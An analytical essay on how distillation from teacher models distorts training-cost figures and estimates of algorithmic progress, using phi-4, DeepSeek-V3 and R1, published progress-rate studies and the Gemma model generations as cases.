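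Generating the examples for the R1 students took almost no compute compared with pre-training. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating the examples took substantial compute, because the pre-training data included text written by GPT-4o.

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja et al., 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model pre-trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data took a quarter as much, which would add 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, over 600 times the minimum for the R1 examples.

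Microsoft's collection of synthetic text has about 400 billion tokens, so Epoch AI's estimate implies roughly 5 × 10^11 operations per token. That would fit a teacher with 260 billion active parameters if the developers had kept everything it wrote. The teacher could be much smaller, because they also had a model criticise and rewrite its own drafts, and generated several answers to the same question to see whether they agreed. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so nobody outside the company can check the figure closely.

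Synthetic text makes up most of phi-4's training data, according to Abdin and colleagues. Since the model trained on 10 trillion tokens, it must have gone through its 400 billion synthetic tokens more than ten times on average. This reuse kept the compute for generating the text low. If GPT-4o had written new text for every pass, generating it would have taken about three times as much compute as pre-training the student.

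The teacher's own training compute is harder to add, because OpenAI hasn't published the figure for GPT-4o and phi-4 acquired only some of GPT-4o's abilities. Phi-4 scored 3.0% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, against 39.4% for GPT-4o. But it beat GPT-4o on GPQA, by 56.1% to 50.6%, and on competition mathematics, by 80.4% to 74.6%. Abdin and colleagues take these two wins as evidence that their methods go beyond distillation.

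Phi-4 probably did more than imitate its teacher, GPT-4o, since a student that only imitated its teacher would be unlikely to beat it. But phi-4 could still have received a lot from GPT-4o. Taking the majority answer from many of a teacher's attempts can produce data more accurate than the teacher usually is, but the teacher still has to generate every attempt. Counting all of GPT-4o's training compute toward phi-4 would overstate what phi-4 received, while counting none of it would ignore the source of much of phi-4's training text.

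### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

The best-known dispute over a model's cost involves DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

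Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) call this way of counting myopic in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They point out that DeepSeek distilled V3 from the stronger R1 but left R1's training out of V3's cost, and conclude that V3 cost much more than $6 million. DeepSeek had not yet published R1's costs when the paper was written.

According to its two papers, DeepSeek built both R1 and V3, the version for ordinary users, from V3-Base. It used text from what it calls one of the R1 series of models to teach V3 to check and correct its work. It also trained R1 on some of the examples it had prepared for V3.

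| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training V3-Base | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending it to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training V3 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

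Adding all the costs that DeepSeek reports for R1 raises the cost of V3 by 5%, but leaves it under $6 million. Casper and colleagues are right that DeepSeek left out the teacher, but on these figures the omission is small, because most of the teacher's cost was for its base model, which DeepSeek had already counted.

This calculation has two gaps. First, DeepSeek doesn't name the R1 model that taught V3. Abdin and colleagues mention an early version, R1-Lite-Preview, that was already available in late 2024. If that was the teacher and it had a different base model, the table omits the base model's pre-training. Second, DeepSeek says it first tried its methods on a smaller model using other chips, but it gives no cost for that work.

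R1's cost depends heavily on whether its base model is counted. DeepSeek reports $294,000, which covers only the work done after V3-Base. Including V3-Base raises the cost to about $5.86 million, twenty times as much. DeepSeek spent $5.87 million on V3 and R1 together. Adding R1's $5.86 million to V3's $5.576 million gives over $11 million because it counts V3-Base twice.

According to ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water*, some people doubted that the runs could have been so cheap. The arithmetic supports DeepSeek. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a general formula to predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip hours from V3's design, close to the reported 2.8 million. It puts the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumes a much lower price per hour. Epoch AI also found no sign that DeepSeek had under-reported. It calculated that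 the chips ran at only about 23% of their peak speed during pre-training, so the run was, if anything, expensive for its size.

The software developer Simon Willison noted that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many chip hours as training V3. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses 405 billion parameters for each token and V3 uses 37 billion, which is also a ratio of 11. The difference in chip hours therefore comes almost entirely from V3's design, not from distillation from R1. Distillation does help to explain why V3 scores so well for the compute it used, since DeepSeek credits distillation with a notable improvement in reasoning.

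The experiments that DeepSeek left out probably matter more to the total than the teacher. Denain and Wu put final training runs at 9.6% of all spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Zhipu and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, its $5.87 million of final runs would imply total compute spending of between $26 million and $61 million. This estimate is rough, since it rests on three companies and wide margins of error. The experiments presumably also helped with DeepSeek's later models, so counting their full cost toward V3 and R1 would raise the same problem as counting a shared teacher's full cost toward one student.

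## How far does distillation inflate estimates of algorithmic progress?

Estimates of algorithmic progress start from a list of models with their release dates, capability and training compute. These lists usually leave out the teacher's compute, so the capability a student gained from its teacher is counted as algorithmic progress. The size of the error depends on which models are included, how the analyst measures capability and how many years the list covers.

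*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by 3× to 60× a year. A hundredfold fall would take a little over four years at the lowest rate and less than fourteen months at the highest.

The 3× estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The 60× estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ho and colleagues estimated about 6× in 2025 using their Rosetta Stone scale. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied the price of running models instead of the compute used to train them, and attributed a price fall of about 3× a year to better algorithms.

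| Estimate | Models covered | Measure of capability | Annual fall | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012 to 2023 | Predicting human-written text | About 3× in pre-training compute | Not treated separately |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2023 to 2025 | Combined scale from 38 benchmarks | About 6× in training compute, range 1× to 50× | Dropped |
| Scher (MIRI), 2025 | 2023 to 2025 | Average of 10 benchmarks | 16× to 60× in training compute | Kept |
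| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | April 2024 to November 2025 | Score on a single benchmark | About 3× in running cost, after adjusting for chips and competition | Kept |

Anson Ho, first author of both studies cited under his name, reviewed this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess for algorithmic progress is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and he says the guess might change from one day to the next.

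### How a one-off saving becomes a yearly rate

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by 3× every year, and having a teacher cuts a student's compute by a further 6×, the upper bound that Epoch AI drew from Olmo 3. If every model in the comparison had a teacher, the 6× saving applies at both the start and the end of the period, so it cancels out and the analyst correctly measures 3× a year. If developers adopted distillation during the period, the saving is counted as part of the trend, and it inflates the annual estimate more when the period is shorter.

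| Length of the period | Measured rate if the true rate is 3× |
|---|---|
| Ten years | 3.6× a year |
| Two years | 7.3× a year |
| Nine months | 33× a year |

Distillation probably had little effect on the data in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and because the study covers eleven years, its estimate would be fairly safe even if the effect were larger. The researchers used evaluations of more than 200 language models on standard collections of English text, which measured how much probability each model gave to the words that actually came next. They then fitted a scaling law like the ones in earlier sections, but assumed that better methods make each parameter and each training token count for a fixed percentage more every year. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two rates of improvement add together. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about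 every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

The 3× estimate excludes post-training by design, although most distillation of reasoning happens there, and copying a teacher's solutions to mathematics problems does little to help a model predict encyclopaedia articles. The estimate is therefore more likely to understate than overstate how quickly followers catch up today.

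A different problem with the estimate shows that measured progress can be fast without any teachers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the 2024 figures imply pre-training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, they trained small models with and without particular innovations. All the innovations together gave a gain of 7.9×, less than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying their separate gains, so their effects partly overlap.

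The largest contribution came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, with the LSTM needing 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the size of 2023 models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360× gain. They attributed 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a later correction in how developers divided compute between parameters and training text.

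If this is right, much of the measured yearly progress came from developers training larger models, which gained more from two old improvements. But the largest model in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the results are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute.

### Working through the Rosetta Stone estimate

The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues covers the years in which distillation became routine. In its formula, C = k log F + b, k is the return to extra compute and b the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, solving for F shows that the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of

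exp(Δb / k)

Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier of capability. With their average k of 0.168, the annual gain is exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6×. With the k of 0.12 that they measured for the Llama 3.1 family, the same rise in b gives about 12×.

Even 12× is too low for that k, because Δb itself depends on k. Nobody observes b directly. It is what remains of a model's capability after subtracting the part that compute explains, so

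Δb = ΔC − k Δ(log F)

A smaller k gives compute less of the credit and leaves more for methods. When Ho and colleagues re-estimated Δb for a k of 0.12, it rose to 0.40 and the annual gain to about 20×. Substituting the second formula into the first shows why the result is so sensitive:

annual gain = exp(ΔC / k) ÷ G

G is the factor by which training compute grows each year, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a value of 4.1. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year on this scale. With these figures, the formula gives 6.4× for a k of 0.168 and 24× for a k of 0.12, close to the published results. Because k is in the exponent, a modest error in it changes the estimate a lot.

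Distillation can inflate estimates of algorithmic progress by lowering the measured k. To measure k, the researchers compare small and large models from one family. Suppose the largest model has 100 times the compute of the smallest. With a true k of 0.168, it should be 0.77 units more capable. Now suppose the developer distilled the largest model into the smallest, and this raised the smallest model's capability by 0.15 units, as much as 2.4 times the compute would. The gap shrinks to 0.62, the measured k falls to 0.136, and the estimated annual gain rises from 6× to 14×. If distillation added 0.3 units, equivalent to six times the compute, the estimate would reach about 50×. The methods behind the frontier models would be the same in all three cases.

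This danger applies only to the few models that determine k, which are twelve Llama models in the main analysis. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result and can't explain why its k is so low. As far as they know, Meta did not distil the small Llama 3.1 models. Distillation from an undisclosed teacher would produce a low k, but so could other differences between small and large models, and k alone can't show which is responsible.

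#### Putting the distilled models back

An appendix to the Rosetta Stone paper repeats the analysis with distilled models included. Including them also lets the researchers use Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to estimate k. The table shows the annual fall in compute at the frontier of capability, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Distilled models dropped | Distilled models kept |
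|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2 to 10) | 5× (3 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1 to 10) | 3× (2 to 7) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7 to 50) | 20× (8 to 40) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.15 | – | 8× (4 to 20) |

The overall estimate was about 5× with the distilled models and 6× without them. The choice of model family affects the estimate far more than whether distilled models are included.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that distillation has little effect. The analysis follows models that set a capability record at release. Students seldom do, because their teachers have usually reached that capability first, so adding students to the dataset barely affects the measured trend. Ho and colleagues also followed the models with the highest b at each date, where students should stand out. The results again barely changed (from 8× to 9× for Llama, with no change for the other two Llama families),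 but the confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a substantial effect.

The two datasets may also differ less than their labels suggest, because developers often don't disclose whether a model was distilled. Ho and colleagues suspect that even some frontier models were, such as OpenAI's o3, which may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Their 6× estimate excludes only the models known to be distilled, and the number of others still in the data is unknown.

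Other choices change the result more. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models at once instead of family by family, they got 0.22, and the annual gain fell to 2.7×. They think this k is too high because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the calculation attributes to compute some of the gains from better methods. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gave an annual gain of 20×.

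### Scher's estimate of catch-up progress

Scher did not use k. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), he found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level. The median across levels was 16×, and an average weighted by his confidence in each level was 57×. Taking other studies into account, he settled on 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

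Students count fully in this method, and they are especially likely to end up on the line because it is made up of the models with the least compute of their own. Many of the periods are also short. The table shows four levels, with a rough calculation of how much of the estimated progress would remain if a teacher had cut the later models' compute sixfold but not the first model's.

| Index level | Period | Scher's annual rate | Rate without a one-off sixfold saving |
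|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 months | 8.6× | 4.0× |
| 25 | 12 months | 210× | 34× |
| 30 | 8½ months | 16.6× | 1.3× |
| 40 | 7½ months | 16.5× | 1.0× |

At levels 30 and 40, a single sixfold saving would account for nearly all the measured progress. Nobody knows whether the models on these lines had it, and six is an upper bound taken from a different comparison. The first model on a line may also have been distilled from a stronger model. The line for level 40 begins on the day DeepSeek released R1, and if R1 learned from OpenAI's models, as OpenAI alleges, the starting point already included part of the saving. The calculation shows only that seven or eight months is too short a period to distinguish a steady trend from the spread of a single technique.

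Scher's own check on his result has the same problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it. Scher estimates that it took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, against 8.6 × 10^24 for the older model, an elevenfold reduction, or about 46× a year. But Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models on the outputs of larger ones. If distillation accounts for a threefold saving, the remaining progress is about 8× a year. The newer model also wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index, so part of the saving in training compute came from using more compute each time the model runs.

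In another appendix of the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues applied nearly the same direct method as Scher, but apparently still left out known students, and got rates from 2× to 400× with a median of about 10×. The gap between that median and Scher's 16× is the nearest thing in the literature to a measurement of how much including students raises the estimate. It is a poor measurement because the two analyses use different capability scales and different models, and Ho and colleagues consider the method unreliable with so little data.

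### Should distilled models count?

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to isolate the effect of the final training run's compute. In a later essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives a better argument, which depends on how people use the result.

Analysts often convert compute savings into "effective compute". If a better method lets a developer match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using only 10^24, they assume that using 10^25 FLOP with the new method would match a 10^26 FLOP run with the old one. This is reasonable for an improved network design but not for distillation, because the student needs a teacher as good as the model it is supposed to match, and nobody has trained the 10^26 model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capability without raising the best capability within reach. Forecasts of what the leading laboratories can do next, or of how quickly AI systems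 could improve themselves with a fixed supply of chips, should therefore exclude this saving.

Scher wants to know how soon other developers can reach a level that someone has already reached, and he calls the exclusion unprincipled for that purpose. By default, developers will use existing models to generate synthetic data and logits and to help with their research. Someone worried about the spread of a dangerous capability has no reason to ignore the cheapest way of getting it. He also points out that public information doesn't show which models to exclude, and that including them barely changed the Rosetta Stone result.

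Scher is right about catch-up progress, but his rate depends on followers having access to a teacher. He acknowledges this, citing a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. If the leading laboratories kept their best models private, or stopped others from collecting their outputs on a large scale, catch-up progress would slow even if no method got worse. A forecast that extends 20× a year into the future assumes that strong models will stay about as available as they were between 2023 and 2025.

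The small difference in the appendix can't settle this disagreement, because it comes from an analysis of record-setting models and Scher is interested in the models that follow them.

### Falling prices and the argument over a one-off technique

Another way to measure efficiency is by the cost of running a model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al.) calculates the full cost of a benchmark run from archived token prices and the number of tokens each model used. This accounts for reasoning models with low token prices that use many tokens. Among models with the best combinations of price and score, the cost of reaching a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the paper considers only open models, which sell at close to cost because many companies can host them, and divides out the fall in the price of computing on AI chips. The remaining decline is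 about 3× a year.

These adjustments remove the effects of competition and better chips, but not of distillation. Gundlach and colleagues say that their definition of algorithmic progress includes it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which gives this estimate half the weight in its measure of efficiency, puts the rate at 3.22× for science questions, with a 90% interval from 1.54× to 6.75×. The paper treats the close match with the pre-training rate as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree.

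The rates may be similar by coincidence. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that they have different causes. He thinks the 2024 pre-training estimate mostly reflects the growing advantage of Transformers at larger scale, and that distillation is the main reason running costs fall. As the largest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which then reach levels of quality that used to require a larger, more expensive model. Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, estimates that other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to about 10×, or roughly 30% a year.

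A commenter objected that distillation can't sustain a trend. In the commenter's view, small models improve suddenly when distillation is first invented, but after that the gap between an old small model and a new one should match the gap between their teachers, so distillation contributes nothing further. Byrnes replied with an example in which one developer distils an older Claude model into a student with 100 billion parameters and another distils a newer, better Claude into one with 40 billion. The two students might score the same, because the better teacher makes up for the smaller size. Repeating this with every generation would steadily reduce the model size needed for a given score. The commenter accepted this for students of a fixed size.

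The figures from the Rosetta Stone analysis show how large this continuing effect could be. If frontier developers use 4.1 times as much compute each year, and k is 0.168, larger training runs alone raise a teacher's capability by about 0.24 units a year. A student that uses the same compute each year and stays a constant distance behind its teacher also gains 0.24 units a year. On a chart of capability against compute, this looks like a 4.1× annual improvement in methods, equal to the growth in the teacher's compute. If only half the teacher's gain reaches the student, the apparent improvement is 2× a year.

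The commenter is right that inventing distillation gives a single jump, but students can also improve each year as their teachers' compute grows. That could continue for as long as teachers keep growing and students of the same size can absorb what their teachers learn. The evidence on the capacity gap suggests that students can't keep pace indefinitely. Li found that scores on science questions rose by about 2 points a month among open models of a fixed size. Small models do keep improving, then, as Byrnes's account requires, though better reinforcement learning could produce the same trend.

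Price trends partly support Byrnes. The price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell by 31× a year at the highest scores, compared with 1.7× at the lowest. Distilled models would make prices fall fastest at scores that a teacher model had only recently reached. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation as one possible cause, along with mixture-of-experts designs, which are cheaper to run, but their data can't separate the two. They suspect that competition caused a sudden drop in price among closed models with middling scores.

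A model may also cost less to run because its developer used more compute to train it, either through distillation or by training a small model for longer than usual. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using one to two orders of magnitude more compute in training reduces the compute needed to run a model by about one order of magnitude. This is well worth doing for a model with many millions of users, but total compute falls by less than the drop in price suggests.

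### Selection bias

Some errors in these estimates resemble the effects of distillation but have other causes. Laboratories differ in skill, and the models they have built are not a random sample of those they could have built.

Scher's method is sensitive to which laboratory reaches a level first. xAI was the first to reach level 45, with Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level, apparently with far less compute, according to Epoch AI's data. Scher says the field did not make an order of magnitude of progress in that week, yet the line for level 45 falls by about 30,000× a year and stays very steep without Grok 3. Ho and colleagues noted a similar case. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the reduction would be 5^12, or about 244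 million times. Scher tested his results by dropping models one at a time and concluded that outliers don't drive the overall rate.

Statistical models such as those of Ho and colleagues have a subtler version of the problem. Their 2024 study assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that if the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the analysis attributes some of the gain from methods to compute and underestimates the rate of progress. It overestimates the rate if laboratories with less compute have better methods. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill's argument implies that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

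In the data, a developer that has little compute but distills from a strong teacher looks like a small laboratory with unusually good methods. Because the data look the same in both cases, correcting for selection bias would also remove some of the capability gained through distillation, and correcting for distillation would also remove some real differences in skill.

Those differences can be large even without distillation. Another commenter on Byrnes's article compared Gopher, a Google DeepMind model from 2021, with two model families from 2023. None of the three used distillation, and Gopher reached the same score on a test of common-sense reasoning with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher's better training data, including about 20 times as many books, might explain the gap. Whatever the explanation, the older model was more efficient, so the gap came from differences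 between developers rather than progress over time.

### Practising for the test

Newer models have also been trained more on the kinds of questions used in benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Developers may, for example, add question-and-answer material to the pre-training text or choose the mix of text that gives the best benchmark scores. This can happen without the model seeing the actual benchmark questions.

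One study compared 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, and GSM8K, which tests school mathematics. At equal pre-training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, which reduced the newer models' lead to half a point on both tests, a difference that was not statistically significant.

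In a further experiment, the newer models had no lead on two other benchmarks until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU. This suggests that the models had learned the format, since memorised answers would probably have helped with the original questions too.

For these base models, an analyst would therefore have measured about a year of algorithmic progress, nearly all of which came from practice that took almost no compute. This may not apply to later reasoning models, whose improvement on new mathematics problems is too large to be explained by familiarity with the format. Practice does affect estimates that rely on benchmark scores, including the Rosetta Stone estimate and Scher's. The 2024 study is less affected because it measures how well models predict ordinary text.

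Ho and colleagues looked for the effect in their own data by comparing capability estimates from benchmarks that leading laboratories report in their announcements with estimates from other benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could have arisen by chance. But with a k of 0.168, 0.12 units is equivalent to doubling the training compute, so a bias too small to detect could matter if it built up within a year or two.

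This kind of practice is hard to separate from distillation because the same data can provide both. If a chatbot writes a student model's practice questions and example answers, the student both becomes familiar with the test and learns some of the teacher's reasoning. Giving every model the same practice before comparing them, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, separates the two effects. Any remaining lead may come from a teacher or from better methods, but not from familiarity with the questions.

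### Scher's forecast

Scher made a prediction that could test his rate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Epoch AI estimated that it took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least compute used to reach a score of 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a fall of 20×, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. A critic who thought the method unreliable still predicted about 3 × 10^23, a fall of about 13×. They disagreed much more about how to describe the previous two years.

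The forecast's date has passed, but the forecast is hard to check. The index is an average of benchmarks that its publisher changes as older ones become too easy, as Scher expected, so a score of 65 on a later version may require a better or worse model than it did in 2025. A fair check would involve running the small models of 2026 on the 2025 version of the index and estimating their training compute, which many developers don't publish. It would also have to count only pre-training compute, because most of Scher's figures leave out post-training, but this would understate the total compute of a 2026 model that did much of its learning in reinforcement learning.

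Even if a model trained with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP clearly matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the result would not show how much distillation contributed. That much compute could train a model with 2 billion active parameters on about 16 trillion tokens, and a model that small would very probably have learned from a much larger one to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The result would confirm Scher's rate for catch-up progress, which includes distilled models, but not how much the methods themselves had improved.

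## How does distillation change what a new model generation is credited to?

When a company releases a new small model, it usually compares the model with its previous one of about the same size. If the new model scores ten points higher, readers tend to credit the changes the company describes, such as a new network design, cleaner training text or better post-training. But the company may have trained a much larger model and used it to teach the small one. In that case, part of the gain comes from the compute used to train the larger model, which the comparison leaves out.

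The error is largest when only the newer model had a teacher, because the benefit mostly cancels out when both models had one. Google's Gemma family of open models includes both cases, and Google published enough about the early generations for outsiders to try to estimate the error.

### From Gemma 1 to Gemma 2

*Gemma* (2024) describes the Google DeepMind Gemma team's first two models, and *Gemma 2* (2024), published five months later, describes their successors. The table compares the models. The score is an average over 17 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and own compute is calculated with the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token.

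| | Gemma 1, 2B | Gemma 2, 2B | Gemma 1, 7B | Gemma 2, 9B | Gemma 2, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 2.5 | 2.6 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 27.2 |
| Training tokens (trillions) | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| Layers | 18 | 26 | 28 | 42 | 46 |
| Teacher in pre-training | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Own compute (FLOP) | 4.5 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Average score | 44.2 | 48.7 | 57.9 | 64.9 | 69.4 |

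The new 2B model scored 4.5 points higher than the old one while using 30% less of its own compute. Some of this gain came from better methods. The team made the networks deeper, changed their attention mechanism, and adjusted the mix of training data. On a chart of capability against compute, however, the whole gain looks like an improvement in methods.

The two smaller Gemma 2 models also learned from a larger model's full next-token probabilities throughout pre-training. The teacher was probably the 27B model. The team doesn't name it, but mentions "target distillation from 27B to 9B". If so, calculating the teacher's probabilities for the two trillion tokens the 2B student trained on took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That is three and a half times the student's own compute, not counting the teacher's training.

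The Gemma team made the opposite of the usual mistake and gave distillation too much credit. It noted that the Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 2B models had trained on similar amounts of text, and took Gemma 2's higher score as confirmation that distillation improves quality. But Gemma 2 2B also had a deeper network and a new data mix, which contributed to the score. Comparing the published models can't separate these effects, because the only Gemma 2 model trained without a teacher is the 27B, and Gemma 1 had no model of that size.

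#### How much did the teacher add?

The team also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. They trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens twice, once from scratch and once with a 7B teacher. The average score on three benchmarks was 60.3 without the teacher and 67.7 with it.

That gain of 7.4 points is larger than the whole improvement of 4.5 points between the two released 2B models. The other changes may have made the model worse, but more likely the two averages cover different sets of benchmarks. The team doesn't name the three benchmarks, but they must be easier than the full set, because the model without a teacher scored 60.3 on them after training on a sixth as much text as Gemma 1's 2B model. The released student also trained on four times as many tokens as the student in the ablation, and a teacher should help less as training gets longer.

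A second ablation allows a rougher but fairer comparison. It measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss on ordinary text. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| | 200 million parameters | 400 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 23 | 19 | 17 |
| With a 7B teacher | 21 | 17 | 15 |

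The 400-million-parameter student matched a model two and a half times its size that had no teacher. The 200-million-parameter student performed halfway between two sizes of model trained without a teacher, equivalent to having about 1.4 times its parameters. If all the models trained on the same number of tokens, using a teacher had the same effect as multiplying the student's own training compute by between 1.4 and 2.5.

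The improvement between the released 2B models can also be expressed as a multiple of compute. Gemma 1's 7B model used 6.8 times as much compute as its 2B model and scored 13.7 points higher. Interpolating between those two models on a logarithmic compute scale, a gain of 4.5 points is worth about 1.9 times the compute. Gemma 2's 2B model scored 4.5 points higher than Gemma 1's with 0.7 times the compute, so the total improvement was worth about 2.7 times. On a logarithmic scale, the teacher would account for between a third and nine-tenths of that improvement.

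The range is wide, and the true figure could lie outside it, because the perplexities are rounded to whole numbers, the students were much smaller than 2B, and benchmark scores need not follow perplexity. For the 9B model, the same calculation gives a total improvement of about 1.8 times, with the teacher accounting for just over half of it at the low end and all of it at the high end. The high end is unlikely, because the team found that the deeper network and the new attention design together added 1.7 points on four benchmarks at that size. We can still say with some confidence that the teacher's contribution was not minor.

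The chat versions of the models relied even more on larger models. The team fine-tuned them mostly on answers written by a larger teacher model, then had the teacher score the students' own attempts. It also trained them by reinforcement learning, with answers graded by a reward model about ten times as large as the model being trained. The students' own compute doesn't include any of this.

### Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

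In the next generation, Gemma 3, every size had a teacher. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 256 tokens at each position, sampled from a vocabulary of 262,000. The 27B model had a teacher for the first time, while its number of parameters hardly changed and its own compute rose by only about 7%.

| Test | Gemma 2, 27B | Gemma 3, 27B |
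|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.6 | 89.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge and reasoning) | 56.9 | 67.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 34.3 | 42.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.4 | 29.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.2 | 10.0 |

The Gemma team credits the gains in mathematics, chat and following instructions to a new post-training recipe, which combines distillation from a large teacher with reinforcement learning that included rewards for correct mathematical answers and working code. Crediting the whole gain to better post-training therefore counts some of the teacher's ability as an improvement in method. The pattern of scores doesn't show how much of the gain came from the teacher, because distillation and reinforcement learning would both be expected to raise mathematics much more than factual recall. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training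 Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports that imbalance for distillation, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers would produce it too.

The team doesn't name the teacher. It was presumably larger than the 27B model it taught, which points to one of Google's closed Gemini models. Gemma 3 also uses the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0, so the two models' probabilities could be compared token by token. A Gemini teacher is plausible, but this is still a guess.

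The error can be large for the smaller Gemma 3 models. The team describes the 4B chat model as competitive with Gemma 2's 27B. The 4B model's own compute was about 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so an analyst who accepted the claim would record a 23-fold fall in compute from the 27B model in the seven months between the two reports. The claim is generous, since the 4B model is behind on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and programming, though it is far ahead in mathematics, with 75.6 against 55.6 on MATH.

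An experiment in the same report complicates the earlier evidence on the capacity gap. The team trained the same student model separately with a small teacher and a large one. The small teacher gave better results in short training runs, but the large one did better in long runs. A lab that can train for longer can therefore benefit from a larger teacher, and small-scale ablations may understate that benefit.

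Gemma 4 is harder to analyse because Google published less. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) reports that Google released four sizes on 2 April 2026. In June, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced a 12B model, described as small enough for a laptop. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a December version that predicts how cells respond to drugs.

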